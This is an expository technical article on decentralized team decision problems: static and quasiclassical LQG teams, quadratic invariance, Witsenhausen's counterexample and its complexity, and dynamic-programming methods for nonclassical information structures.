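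The argument needs differentiability as well as convexity. Suppose two people who observe nothing choose real numbers u₁ and u₂ at a cost of

2|u₁ − u₂| + |u₁ + u₂ − 2|.

This cost is convex. It is 2 if both people choose 0, and 0 if both choose 1. The first term has a kink at (0, 0), so either person raises the cost by moving alone, although they lower it if both move together toward 1.

On the other hand, the cost need not be convex in every state of nature. In an example by Yüksel and Saldi, ω is uniform between 0 and 1, and two people choose numbers between 1 and 2. The cost is (u₁ − 2)² + (u₂ − 2)² if ω is at most 0.9, and √(1 + u₁) + √(1 + u₂) otherwise. The second formula is not convex. However, both people observe only whether ω is below 0.1, so they cannot distinguish states above 0.9 from those between 0.1 and 0.9, and the cost averaged over all states above 0.1 is convex. The theorem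 can therefore be applied to the cost averaged over the states that the team's pooled observations do not distinguish.

### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian case

A problem is *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) if the observations are linear in the random variables and decisions, the cost is quadratic, and the random variables are jointly Gaussian. The cost's quadratic term in the decisions must also be positive definite, which makes the cost strictly convex in the decisions.

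In a static LQG team, the optimal policies are linear, plus a constant if the means or the cost require one. Suppose every decision maker except k uses a linear policy. The conditional mean of one Gaussian variable given another is linear, so k's stationarity condition also gives a linear policy. The stationarity conditions for the whole team then become linear equations for the policy coefficients. Ho and Chu show that these equations have exactly one solution. By Radner's theorem, that solution is the unique optimum among all policy profiles, including nonlinear ones.

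As an example, let x, v₁ and v₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The first decision maker sees y₁ = x + v₁, and the second sees s = x + v₂. They choose u₁ and u₂ to minimise

E[(x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²].

They want their decisions to cancel x, but large decisions are expensive. The first decision maker's stationarity condition is

E[x + 2u₁ + u₂ | y₁] = 0.

Given y₁, x and s both have mean y₁/2. The problem is symmetric in the two decision makers, so we can try u₁ = −a·y₁ and u₂ = −a·s. The condition becomes 1/2 − 2a − a/2 = 0, which gives a = 1/5. The expected cost is 3/5, compared with E[x²] = 1 for doing nothing.

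The two decision makers could also find this solution by taking turns to improve their policies. If both coefficients start at 0, the first moves to 1/4, the second responds with 3/16, the first responds with 13/64, and both coefficients approach 1/5.

### Subtracting the effect of earlier decisions

In a dynamic problem, changing one decision maker's policy also changes what others observe. Ho and Chu point out that the expected cost may then not be convex in the policies, even if it is quadratic in the decisions. The observations may also not be Gaussian, because a nonlinear policy can produce decisions with almost any distribution.

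Quasiclassical systems avoid this difficulty. If j's decision affects what k observes, k knows j's data. The team has agreed on its policies, so k can calculate j's decision and subtract its effect. In Ho and Chu's linear model, z_k = H_k ξ + Σ_j D_kj u_j, this leaves only the random part,

s_k = z_k − Σ_j D_kj γ_j(z_j) = H_k ξ,

which does not depend on any decision.

The conversion goes through the precedence graph layer by layer, starting with the decision makers who have no predecessors and whose data are therefore already static. Each step is reversible because decision maker k can recover z_k from s_k by adding the effects back. Nobody gains or loses information, so the static team can achieve the same outcomes as the original team.

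By Radner's theorem, an LQG problem with a quasiclassical information structure then has a unique optimal profile, which is linear in the static data. Subtracting a linear function of earlier data keeps the policies linear, so the optimum is also linear in the original data. The noise terms at different times may be correlated, as long as they are jointly Gaussian.

The conversion does not depend on the cost, and it also works for some nonlinear observations. Once the earlier decisions are fixed, k must be able to recover the static part of the reading from the reading. For example, k can do this with a reading of x³ + u₁, but not with x·u₁, which is 0 for every x when u₁ = 0.

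### Two decision makers with a shared measurement

Now let the first decision affect the second measurement. The first decision maker still sees y₁ = x + v₁. The second sees y₁ and

y₂ = x + u₁ + v₂.

The cost is the same as before. The second decision maker knows y₁, so it can calculate u₁ and recover s = y₂ − u₁ = x + v₂. In the equivalent static team, the first sees y₁ and the second sees y₁ and s.

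Let m be the second decision maker's estimate of x. The three normal variables have equal variances, so

m = E[x | y₁, y₂] = (y₁ + s)/3,

and x still has variance 1/3 around this estimate. The terms in the cost that contain u₂ are (x + u₁ + u₂)² and u₂². Setting the derivative of their conditional mean to zero gives 2(m + u₁ + u₂) + 2u₂ = 0, so

u₂ = −(m + u₁)/2.

The first decision maker's condition is again E[x + 2u₁ + u₂ | y₁] = 0. Given y₁, both x and m have mean y₁/2, so the condition becomes

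y₁/2 + 2u₁ − (y₁/2 + u₁)/2 = 0,

which gives u₁ = −y₁/6. In terms of the actual measurements, the second policy is u₂ = −y₁/9 − y₂/6.

With the best u₂, the total cost is 1/3 + E[(m + u₁)²]/2 + E[u₁²]. Here m + u₁ = y₁/6 + s/3 = x/2 + v₁/6 + v₂/3, which has variance 1/4 + 1/36 + 1/9 = 7/18. The variance of y₁ is 2, so E[u₁²] = 2/36 = 1/18. The expected cost is therefore

1/3 + 7/36 + 1/18 = 7/12,

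compared with 1 for doing nothing.

This system is also classical, since the second decision maker knows the first one's measurement, and dynamic programming gives the same answer. Adding a third decision maker produces a problem that only the conversion can handle. Suppose the third sees y₃ = x + v₃, where v₃ is another independent standard normal variable, and add u₃ inside the first square and u₃² to the cost. The second and third decision makers now have different data, and neither can work out the other's decision, so nobody can go last with full knowledge. The system is still quasiclassical, because the only arrow leads from the first to the second. After the conversion, the stationarity conditions give

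u₁ = −6y₁/43, u₂ = −(3y₁ + 6s)/43, u₃ = −7y₃/43,

with an expected cost of 21/43, or about 0.49.

With two decision makers, removing y₁ from the second one's data makes the problem nonclassical. The second decision maker sees only y₂ = x + u₁ + v₂, so it can no longer calculate u₁ and subtract it. The lowest cost is at least 7/12, since losing data cannot lower a team's lowest cost, but neither dynamic programming nor the conversion gives its exact value. Removing y₁ causes this difficulty only because u₁ affects y₂. If the second decision maker saw s instead of y₂, the pair would form the static team whose cost was 3/5.

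### Quadratic invariance

An engineer may decide from the start to use linear controllers because they are simple to build. *Quadratic invariance* is a test for whether the search for the best linear controller is convex. In a convex search, every local minimum is also a global minimum.

In the example with two decision makers, a linear controller has the form

u₁ = k₁₁y₁, u₂ = k₂₁y₁ + k₂₂y₂.

Substituting y₂ = s + u₁ gives

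u₂ = (k₂₁ + k₂₂k₁₁)y₁ + k₂₂s.

The coefficients on the static data are q₁₁ = k₁₁, q₂₁ = k₂₁ + k₂₂k₁₁ and q₂₂ = k₂₂. The decisions are linear in the q's, so the expected cost is a convex function of them. When the second decision maker sees y₁, k₂₁ can take any value, and so can all three q's. The engineer can therefore find the best q's by a convex search and then calculate k₂₁ = q₂₁ − q₂₂q₁₁.

Without y₁, k₂₁ must be 0, so the q's must satisfy q₂₁ = q₂₂q₁₁, which defines a curved surface. For example, (q₁₁, q₂₁, q₂₂) can be (1, 1, 1) or (−1, 1, −1), but not their average, (0, 1, 0). The engineer could calculate the cost of the average, but no permitted controller would produce those values.

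In the general test, the controller is u = Ky, the matrix G describes how decisions affect measurements, and S is the set of controllers that the information structure permits. S is quadratically invariant if KGK belongs to S for every K in S. In the example, the only nonzero entry of KGK is k₂₂k₁₁, in the position of the second decision maker's gain on y₁. If the second decision maker cannot see y₁, that entry must be zero for every controller in S, so S is not quadratically invariant.

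When S specifies only who sees which measurement, the test is whether k sees every measurement that j sees whenever j's decision affects a measurement that k sees. Rotkowitz proved in 2008 that this condition is equivalent to the quasiclassical one wherever both definitions apply.

The equivalence is useful because the two conditions support different conclusions. In an LQG problem, partial nesting guarantees that some linear controller is optimal. Quadratic invariance means that the search for the best linear controller can be written as a convex problem, for expected quadratic cost and many other performance measures. It also covers problems that Ho and Chu's definition excludes, including feedback loops in which subsystems affect one another. Rotkowitz's paper left open whether linear controllers are optimal in all such problems.

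Both tests depend only on who affects what and who sees what, so a problem can fail them and still have a linear optimum for a particular cost function. Rotkowitz notes that this happens in Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample for some values of its constants.

### Costs that are not quadratic

With other costs, the conversion still produces a static team, but that team may be hard to optimise. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts Radner's linear solution with a result by Tsitsiklis and Athans, who proved that static team problems are NP-hard in general.<br>

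No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem in polynomial time. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* develops one way to reduce the computation, which is to compress each decision maker's measurements into a shorter summary that keeps all the information useful to the team.

Convex problems are more manageable even when the cost is not quadratic. *Team Problems and Stochastic* (2025) treats the limits on information as linear constraints and assigns Lagrange multipliers to them. This idea goes back to Rockafellar and Wets. Each decision maker may at first use the full state of nature, and the multipliers then remove any advantage from using data that the decision maker does not have. In the static example, the multiplier for the first decision is −2(x + 2u₁ + u₂). Its mean given y₁ is zero, which is Radner's stationarity condition again.

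Linear policies may no longer be optimal when the objective changes. Rotkowitz cites an example in which the designer wants to limit the largest possible output rather than the average squared output. A nonlinear controller does better than any linear one, even though the information is fully centralised. Changing the objective can also make linear controllers optimal in a nonclassical system. They are optimal in Witsenhausen's 1968 system if the designer minimises the worst-case ratio of output size to disturbance size.

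Mahajan, Martins and Yüksel (2013) point out in *Static LQG Teams with Countably Infinite Players* that the usual proof that linear policies are optimal does not extend to infinitely many decision makers who minimise their average cost. Linear policies therefore need a separate justification in infinite-horizon quasiclassical problems, and the paper gives conditions under which they are optimal.

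### Why equilibria may change

The subtraction s = y₂ − γ₁(y₁) uses the first decision maker's policy, so if that policy changes, the same rule based on y₂ becomes a different rule based on s. The conversion still preserves a team's optimal profiles, because team optimality compares whole profiles. But person-by-person optimality considers a change in one policy while the others stay fixed, and the two forms of the problem hold different rules fixed.

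Sanjari and colleagues show the effect with a team whose cost, for one choice of constants, is

u₁²/2 + 2(u₂ − ω)² − (u₁ − u₂ + ω)².

The second decision maker sees ω + u₁. Suppose the first chooses 0 and the second sets u₂ equal to its reading. If the first changes u₁ alone, u₂ changes with it and the cost becomes 5u₁²/2, so the first cannot gain. The second cannot gain either, so the profile is person-by-person optimal. In the static form, the second decision maker's rule is u₂ = ω, which does not respond to u₁. If the first changes u₁, the cost becomes −u₁²/2, so the profile is no longer person-by-person optimal. This cost is not convex, and the team can lower it without limit.

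In a game, the conversion can remove every equilibrium. In a simplified version of another of their examples, the first player observes nothing and tries to minimise the squared distance of the total ω + u₁ + u₂ from 1, while the second tries to minimise its squared distance from 0. If the second player sees ω + u₁, it can choose u₂ = −(ω + u₁), which makes the total 0 whatever the first player does, so u₁ = 0 is part of an equilibrium.

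In the static form, the second player sees only ω and has to subtract the decision it expects the first player to make. Whatever number it expects, the first player would do better by choosing that number plus 1. So no pair of policies is an equilibrium, even though each player's costs are convex and both forms allow the same outcomes.

Sanjari and colleagues also give conditions under which the equilibria match. One set requires smooth, convex costs and policies that respond linearly to earlier decisions. If one decision maker affects what another observes, their costs must also be proportional, as they always are in a team. For zero-sum games, the cost must instead be convex in the minimiser's decisions and concave in the maximiser's.

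Another solution is to let players see the decisions that affect their readings. They can then subtract what the others actually did, so the conversion no longer depends on anyone's policy, and the equilibria of the two forms correspond. However, both games being compared then have shared decisions, and sharing decisions can itself add equilibria. *Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems* (1978) reports this for LQG games with a one-step delay. When the players share only their observations, the equilibrium is unique and linear, apart from a possible constant. It is no longer unique when they also share their decisions.

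## Solving nonclassical problems

Dynamic programming and subtraction both rely on later decision makers knowing the data behind earlier decisions. In version 4 of the coin problem, A sees coin X and B sees only A's decision a, so B cannot interpret a without knowing A's policy. But A's best policy depends on how B will interpret a. The designer therefore has to choose the two policies together, even though the order of decisions is fixed.

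### Decisions that carry information

Suppose B has to name the face of X, an error incurs a loss of 1, and A's decision incurs no loss. A and B each have four policies: always 0, always 1, copy what they see, and do the opposite. If both copy, then b = a = X and B is never wrong. B is also never wrong if both do the opposite. If one copies and the other does the opposite, B is always wrong. In the remaining 12 of the 16 pairs, at least one policy is constant, and B is wrong half the time.

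In four of those 12 pairs, both decisions are constant, and neither person can improve the result alone. B learns nothing about the coin if A always makes the same choice, and A's decision has no effect if B always gives the same answer. These pairs are person-by-person optimal, but their expected cost is 1/2, while the optimum is 0. Radner's theorem rules this out only for static teams with smooth, convex costs.

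When A copies X, A is *signalling*, which means using a decision to convey information to someone who observes that decision or its effects. Signalling requires a shared convention, and two work perfectly here: A and B both copy, or both do the opposite. If each instead tosses a private coin to choose between the conventions, B is wrong half the time. The expected cost is therefore not convex in the policies, and a search that improves one policy at a time may stop at a poor combination of policies.

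### Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample

The counterexample adds noise to the signal and makes signalling expensive. A system starts at a random position x₀, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and moves the system by u₁. The second sees the new position with an error v, which is an independent standard normal variable, and makes the final move:

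x₁ = x₀ + u₁,

y = x₁ + v,

x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

The controllers minimise E[k²u₁² + x₂²], where the constant k sets the size of the penalty on the first move. The second move carries no penalty. The inverted pendulum described at the start has this form.

The first decision affects y, but the second controller does not know x₀, so the system fails the containment test and is nonclassical. If the second controller also saw x₀, the first could do nothing and the second could bring the system to 0 at no cost. The quasiclassical expansion therefore gives only the trivial lower bound of 0.

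Once the first policy is fixed, the second controller's best decision is the conditional mean of x₁ given y. Witsenhausen showed that the expected cost is then

k²E[u₁²] + 1 − I,

where I is the Fisher information of y, the average squared slope of the logarithm of its probability density. It is at most 1, and it comes close to 1 when x₁ takes only a few, widely separated values. The designer wants a small first move and a large I, and the resulting expression is not convex in the first policy.

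Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Suppose the first controller uses a linear rule, so that x₁ = λx₀. With the best second policy, the expected cost is

(1 − λ)² + 25λ²/(1 + 25λ²).

This cost has two equal minima of 0.96. At λ ≈ 0.958, the first controller does almost nothing and leaves the work to the second, while at λ ≈ 0.042 it does nearly all the work itself. Between them, at λ ≈ 0.303, the cost reaches a local maximum of about 1.18. If the first controller did nothing at all, the cost would be 0.9615. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) points out that linear signalling reduces this by only 0.16%.

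If one controller uses a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear, so neither controller can improve any of these three linear pairs by changing only its own rule, not even the pair at the local maximum. They are the same kind of trap as the constant policies in version 4.

Witsenhausen avoided the trap by changing both policies at once. In his nonlinear design, the first controller moves the system to 5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell these two points apart, and it almost never fails because an error requires noise of more than 5 in the wrong direction. The expected cost of the first move is 0.04 × 50 × (1 − √(2/π)) ≈ 0.404, and the second stage adds almost nothing. Zhu and Başar reduce the total cost to about 0.365 by moving the two points to about ±4, which shortens the average first move.

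More points shorten the first move because the nearest point is then closer. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* describes a search by Lee, Lau and Ho in which seven levels gave the best result: 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. Slightly sloping steps did better than flat ones because a slope lets the first controller move a little less, and the second controller can partly correct the difference.

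| First controller's policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| move to 0 exactly | 1 |
| do nothing | 0.9615 |
| best linear rule | 0.96 |
| move to 5 or −5 | 0.4043 |
| move to about 4 or −4 | 0.3648 |
| best policy found by numerical search | about 0.167 |

The last figure comes from an iterative search that uses methods from coding theory and assumes nothing about the shape of the policies. In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems*, Tseng (2019) improved on a later search algorithm that had given the best known results.

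### Where linear policies are optimal

Witsenhausen proved in 1968 that an optimal pair of policies exists, but did not find it. In October 2026, Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined exactly when the optimum is linear. If σ is at most 1/2, it is linear for every positive k. If σ is larger, it is linear exactly when k is at least

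k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the only number between 0 and 1 for which σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. On or above this threshold, the optimal pair is unique and the first policy is x₁ = αx₀, with α given by

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

For σ = 5, the threshold is about 1.98, so the benchmark with k = 0.2 is far inside the nonlinear region.

The proof considers very large starting positions. Suppose x₁/x₀ approaches a fixed limit as x₀ grows. The first controller could instead send every position beyond some distant point T to a single point cT, and the second could treat any reading near cT as exactly cT. If this change lowers the cost for some c, the original pair of policies was not optimal. This gives a necessary condition for any optimal policy with such a limit. Lu and Li then compare probability distributions to obtain a condition that guarantees a linear optimum. The two conditions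 are the same, so the boundary is exact.

Below the threshold, the ratio x₁/x₀ under an optimal first policy keeps fluctuating between two different values as x₀ grows. No function made of finitely many polynomial pieces behaves like this. Lu and Li prove more generally that no optimal first policy is *tame*, meaning definable in a system where every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. A policy with finitely many steps therefore cannot be optimal. However, *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* shows that finite approximations work for the counterexample, so such policies can come as close to the optimal cost as desired.

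For k = σ = 1, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* reports a solution almost identical to the best linear one, with a cost of 0.4185, and places the problem in the linear region. But Lu and Li's formula gives a threshold of about 1.57 for σ = 1, which puts the problem below the boundary, so some nonlinear pair must be slightly better. Such gains are easy to miss. Lu and Li's own numerical search found an improvement over the best linear cost at none of the 86 points tested above the boundary and at only 39 of the 106 below it, perhaps because some gains come only from rare, extreme positions.

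The counterexample is solved on one side of the boundary, but nobody has found the minimum cost or a formula for the optimal policies on the other side, which includes the benchmark.

Longer chains of controllers are less well understood. Zhu and Başar study a version in which each controller after the first sees only a noisy reading of the position produced by the previous one. A controller in the middle has to interpret one signal and send another with the same move. With three controllers, σ = 5 and k = 0.2 for the first two moves, they found three local minima among linear policies. The first controller does nearly all the work in one, leaves nearly all of it to the last controller in another, and shares it with the middle controller in the third. Sharing has a cost of about 0.901, compared with about 0.958 for each of the other two. Sharing is best only when σ is between about 4.68 and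 5.31, and the best linear policy changes abruptly at either end of that range. An engineer who started from the best design for σ = 5 and adjusted it gradually as σ changed could therefore miss the new optimum.

### The discrete version

The counterexample remains difficult even when positions and noise take only finitely many values. In 1986, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some pair of policies in a discrete version has an expected cost below a given limit is *NP-complete*. One can check a proposed pair quickly, but a fast general method for finding one would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof builds on three-dimensional matching, the problem of choosing triples so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen triple.

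Approximate solutions can be just as hard to find. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) constructs problems with n equally likely starting positions and at most n² equally likely noise values. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a pair of policies whose cost is within a factor of n^(2−ε) of the optimum.

This result depends on choosing the noise distribution freely. With Gaussian noise, designers can do much better. In a vector version of the counterexample, each controller handles a long list of positions at once. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) report in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* that, as the list becomes infinitely long, certain step-like policies stay within a constant factor of the optimal cost for all values of k and σ. They also derive a lower bound for lists of finite length.

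Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that static teams can also be NP-hard, so NP-hardness does not separate nonclassical systems from the other classes. The difference is clearer in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, where a quasiclassical structure, unlike a nonclassical one, guarantees a linear optimum.

### Costs that keep linear policies optimal

A nonclassical problem may still have a linear optimal policy. *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (Bansal and Başar, 1987) studies a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's counterexample. It shows that linear policies are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions.

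To see what this means, treat x₁ as the first decision, which makes no difference because the first controller knows x₀. The original cost is k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − u₂)², and expanding the last square gives the product x₁u₂. Now keep the same observations but change the cost to

k²x₁² + (x₀ − u₂)².

The second controller now has to estimate the system's initial state instead of its current state. The only products in the cost that involve a decision are the square of each decision and x₀u₂.

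This is a standard communication problem, in which the first controller sends x₀ through a noisy channel at a cost proportional to the power P = E[x₁²]. Information theory shows that no code, linear or not, can reduce the expected squared error below σ²/(1 + P). The linear rule x₁ = (√P/σ)x₀ achieves this limit. For k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best power is P = 24, and the expected cost is 0.04 × 24 + 25/25 = 1.96.

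The information fields are the same as in the counterexample, but here one can find the optimum in a few lines. The worst-case objective mentioned earlier also makes the problem easier to solve, as Rotkowitz showed in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2006). Before turning to a general method, an analyst should therefore check whether the cost gives any decision maker a reason to signal with a nonlinear policy.

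### Choosing the policies one by one

Witsenhausen's *standard form*, published in 1973, makes dynamic programming possible for any ordered common-cost problem. It uses an imaginary planner who sees none of the observations and chooses the policies in the order of the decisions. At step k, the planner knows the policies chosen so far and can calculate π_k, the joint distribution of the state of nature and the earlier decisions. The calculation runs backwards:

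V_(N+1)(π) = the expected cost under π,

V_k(π) = min over γ_k of V_(k+1)(π′),

where π′ is the distribution that results from π when decision maker k follows γ_k.

In version 4, suppose again that each choice of 1 by A costs 1/4. The planner considers A's four policies and finds B's best response to each.

| A's policy | What a reveals about X | B's chance of error | A's expected charge | Total |
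|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| always 1 | nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| copy X | everything | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| opposite of X | everything | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The planner's distribution π contains the effect of A's policy, so the planner can compare B's possible answers.

The method requires a fixed order of decisions, a common cost and agreed probabilities, but it places no condition on what each decision maker knows. The planner must therefore choose among whole policies instead of single decisions. Someone who sees ten coin flips and chooses 0 or 1 has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, and the planner may have to compare all of them for every distribution that could arise. In the counterexample, the planner must first choose the function that turns x₀ into x₁, which is the original problem.

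### Using what everyone knows

The planner in the standard form ignores all observations, although some of them may be available to everybody who still has to act. Nayyar and Teneketzis (2019) use these observations to divide the problem into smaller parts. If the decision makers act in the order 1, …, N, the *common knowledge* at step k is

C_k = J_k ∩ J_(k+1) ∩ … ∩ J_N,

the events that decision maker k and everyone after k can settle. Common knowledge can only grow, because C_(k+1) leaves out the requirement that k can settle the event.

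The planner now observes the common knowledge. For each cell of C_k, it chooses a rule that maps the rest of k's data to a decision. It replaces π_k with the conditional distribution of the state of nature and the earlier decisions, given the common knowledge and the rules chosen so far.

The signalling problem shows what this saves if we add a second fair coin, Y, so that A sees X and Y, and B sees Y and a. A's penalty for choosing 1 is 1/4 if Y shows tails and 5/4 if it shows heads. The common knowledge at A's step consists of the events determined by Y, so the planner can solve a separate problem for each face of Y.

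- If Y shows tails, copying X costs 1/8 on average and B makes no errors. This is better than an error half the time.
- If Y shows heads, copying X would cost 5/8. A should always choose 0 and let B guess, at an expected cost of 1/2.

The lowest expected cost is (1/8 + 1/2)/2 = 5/16. For each face of Y, the planner compares four rules for A, so it compares eight rules in total instead of A's 16 policies. With ten shared coins in place of Y, it would compare 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 rules instead of 4¹⁰²⁴ policies. Everything B knows at its step is common knowledge because nobody acts later, so the planner chooses B's answer directly.

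In a classical system, the information fields grow along the order, so C_k = J_k. No one has private data, each rule is a single decision, and the method becomes ordinary dynamic programming. If the decision makers have nothing in common, the method resembles the standard form and saves little. This happens in the counterexample, where x₀ and the noisy reading y are correlated but have no informative event in common. Nayyar and Teneketzis prove their result for finite problems.

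### Delayed sharing

Control stations that exchange data with a delay of n time steps are a natural test of these ideas. At time t, each station knows its own measurements and decisions so far, as well as those of all stations up to time t − n. This pattern is the quasiclassical one discussed earlier when n = 1, but is generally nonclassical when n = 2.

The shared data grow without limit, so engineers want to summarise them. In his 1971 paper on separating estimation and control, Witsenhausen asserted that a station could replace the shared data with the probability distribution of the system's state at time t − n + 1, the first time the data do not cover. Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand proved in 1978 that this is correct for a one-step delay but fails for longer delays.

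A small problem shows what goes wrong. At time 1, station 1 measures p and station 2 measures q, which are independent standard normal variables. The state then becomes s = p + q. At time 2, station 2 chooses u, knowing only q. At time 3, station 1 chooses w. The cost is

(s − u − w)² + w².

With a two-step delay, station 1 knows p and q at time 3, but not u. Since it knows station 2's policy, it can calculate u from q and choose w = (s − u)/2, which leaves a cost of (s − u)²/2. Station 2 therefore does best to set u equal to its estimate of s, which is q. Station 1 then chooses w = p/2, and the expected cost is 1/2.

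Under the asserted rule, station 1 would keep only the distribution of s given p and q. Since p + q = s, this distribution puts all its probability on the true value of s. The separate values of p and q are lost, so station 1 can no longer calculate u exactly. The best remaining policies are u = 2q/3 and w = s/3, with an expected cost of 2/3. The summary describes the state at time 2 perfectly, but it omits the data that station 2 used for its decision at that time. With a one-step delay, station 1 would have received u by time 3, and the problem would not arise.

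In 2011, Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published a correct replacement. They treated the shared data as common knowledge and let a planner choose rules for how the stations use their private data. The planner needs the joint distribution, given the shared data, of the current state and everything the stations have not yet shared. In the example, station 1 needs this joint distribution of s and u to calculate w. An equivalent summary combines Witsenhausen's distribution with the rules the stations used during the last n − 1 steps.

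These summaries do not grow over time but are larger for longer delays, because each station then has more private data. They also depend on the policies in use, unlike the distribution in the 1971 assertion. An engineer therefore cannot design the estimator first and the controller afterwards, as the original separation would have allowed.

### Changing the probabilities

Another approach is the static reduction used earlier for a system without a fixed order. Witsenhausen introduced it in 1988 for a large class of ordered problems. In the counterexample, one replaces the reading y with a standard normal variable that is independent of x₀ and multiplies the cost by

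exp(x₁y − x₁²/2).

This factor is the probability density of y when the system is at x₁, divided by its density when the system is at 0.

The result is a static team, but Radner's theorem does not apply because the new cost is not convex. For fixed x₀, y and u₂, the cost approaches 0 as x₁ tends to ±∞ and is positive in between. The reduction moves the difficulty of signalling from the observations to the cost.

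Static reduction is still useful for proving that an optimum exists. Yüksel's results guarantee an optimal profile without randomisation if the cost function after the reduction is continuous in the decisions and a technical condition prevents probability from escaping to infinity along a sequence of ever better profiles. Zhu and Başar use this argument to prove that their chains of controllers have optimal policies for any number of controllers.

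The reduction also gives equations that an optimal pair must satisfy. Because the observations no longer depend on the policies, one can vary one policy at a time and set the derivative of the cost to zero. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* does this for a general class of problems with several stations and several time steps. Applied to the counterexample, with x₁ = f(x₀) and u₂ = g(y), its conditions are

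f(x₀) = x₀ − (1/k²) E[(x₁ − u₂) + ½(y − x₁)(x₁ − u₂)² | x₀],

g(y) = E[x₁ | y].

In the first equation, the term x₁ − u₂ accounts for the direct effect of the first move on the final position, and the next term accounts for signalling, because changing x₁ also changes the probability distribution of the second controller's observation.

These conditions would guarantee an optimum if the adjusted cost were convex in all the decisions together. Without convexity, they may have several solutions. In the benchmark, the nonlinear optimum satisfies both equations, and so do all three linear pairs described earlier, whose costs are 0.96, 0.96 and about 1.18. The paper's theorem that the solution is unique therefore cannot hold for the benchmark.

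To solve the equations numerically, the paper replaces the integrals with weighted sums over seven points. For the benchmark, this gives levels of 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8 and a cost of about 0.171, slightly above the best known value. An analyst using this method should start from many different policies and compare the costs of the solutions, because a good signalling policy and a poor linear one can both satisfy the equations.
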